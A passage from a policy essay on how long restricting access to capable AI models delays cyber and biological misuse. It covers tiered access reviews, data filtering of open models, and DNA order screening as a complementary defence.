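In cybersecurity, then, restricting access to a model delays attackers by roughly half a year for each new level of ability. After that, the restriction mostly burdens penetration testers, though it may still deny attackers a cheaper or more convenient tool. A developer could therefore build a review into each restriction. If an open model matched the restricted one at exploiting known flaws, for example, the developer could allow that work in a lower access tier while still restricting attacks on hardened browsers. OpenAI's policy on marginal risk already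 permits some loosening of this kind.

Half a year is too short to prepare a population for an engineered virus, so restricting access to AI's biological capabilities needs help from other measures to do lasting good. Developers of open language models could, for example, filter their training data. The leading open models are far larger than any in the AISI study, so undoing their filters should take more resources. O'Brien and colleagues tested a model with only 6.9 billion parameters, however, so their results give little idea of how much more.

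Restricting access to a hosted language model can also limit what people do with open biological tools. Someone who downloads a protein model still has to prepare the data, choose sensible designs and plan experiments. A hosted AI agent could do much of that work, so blocking access to it withholds help that the protein model doesn't provide. Open agents will probably weaken this protection too, but DNA suppliers can screen orders regardless of which model produced the design.
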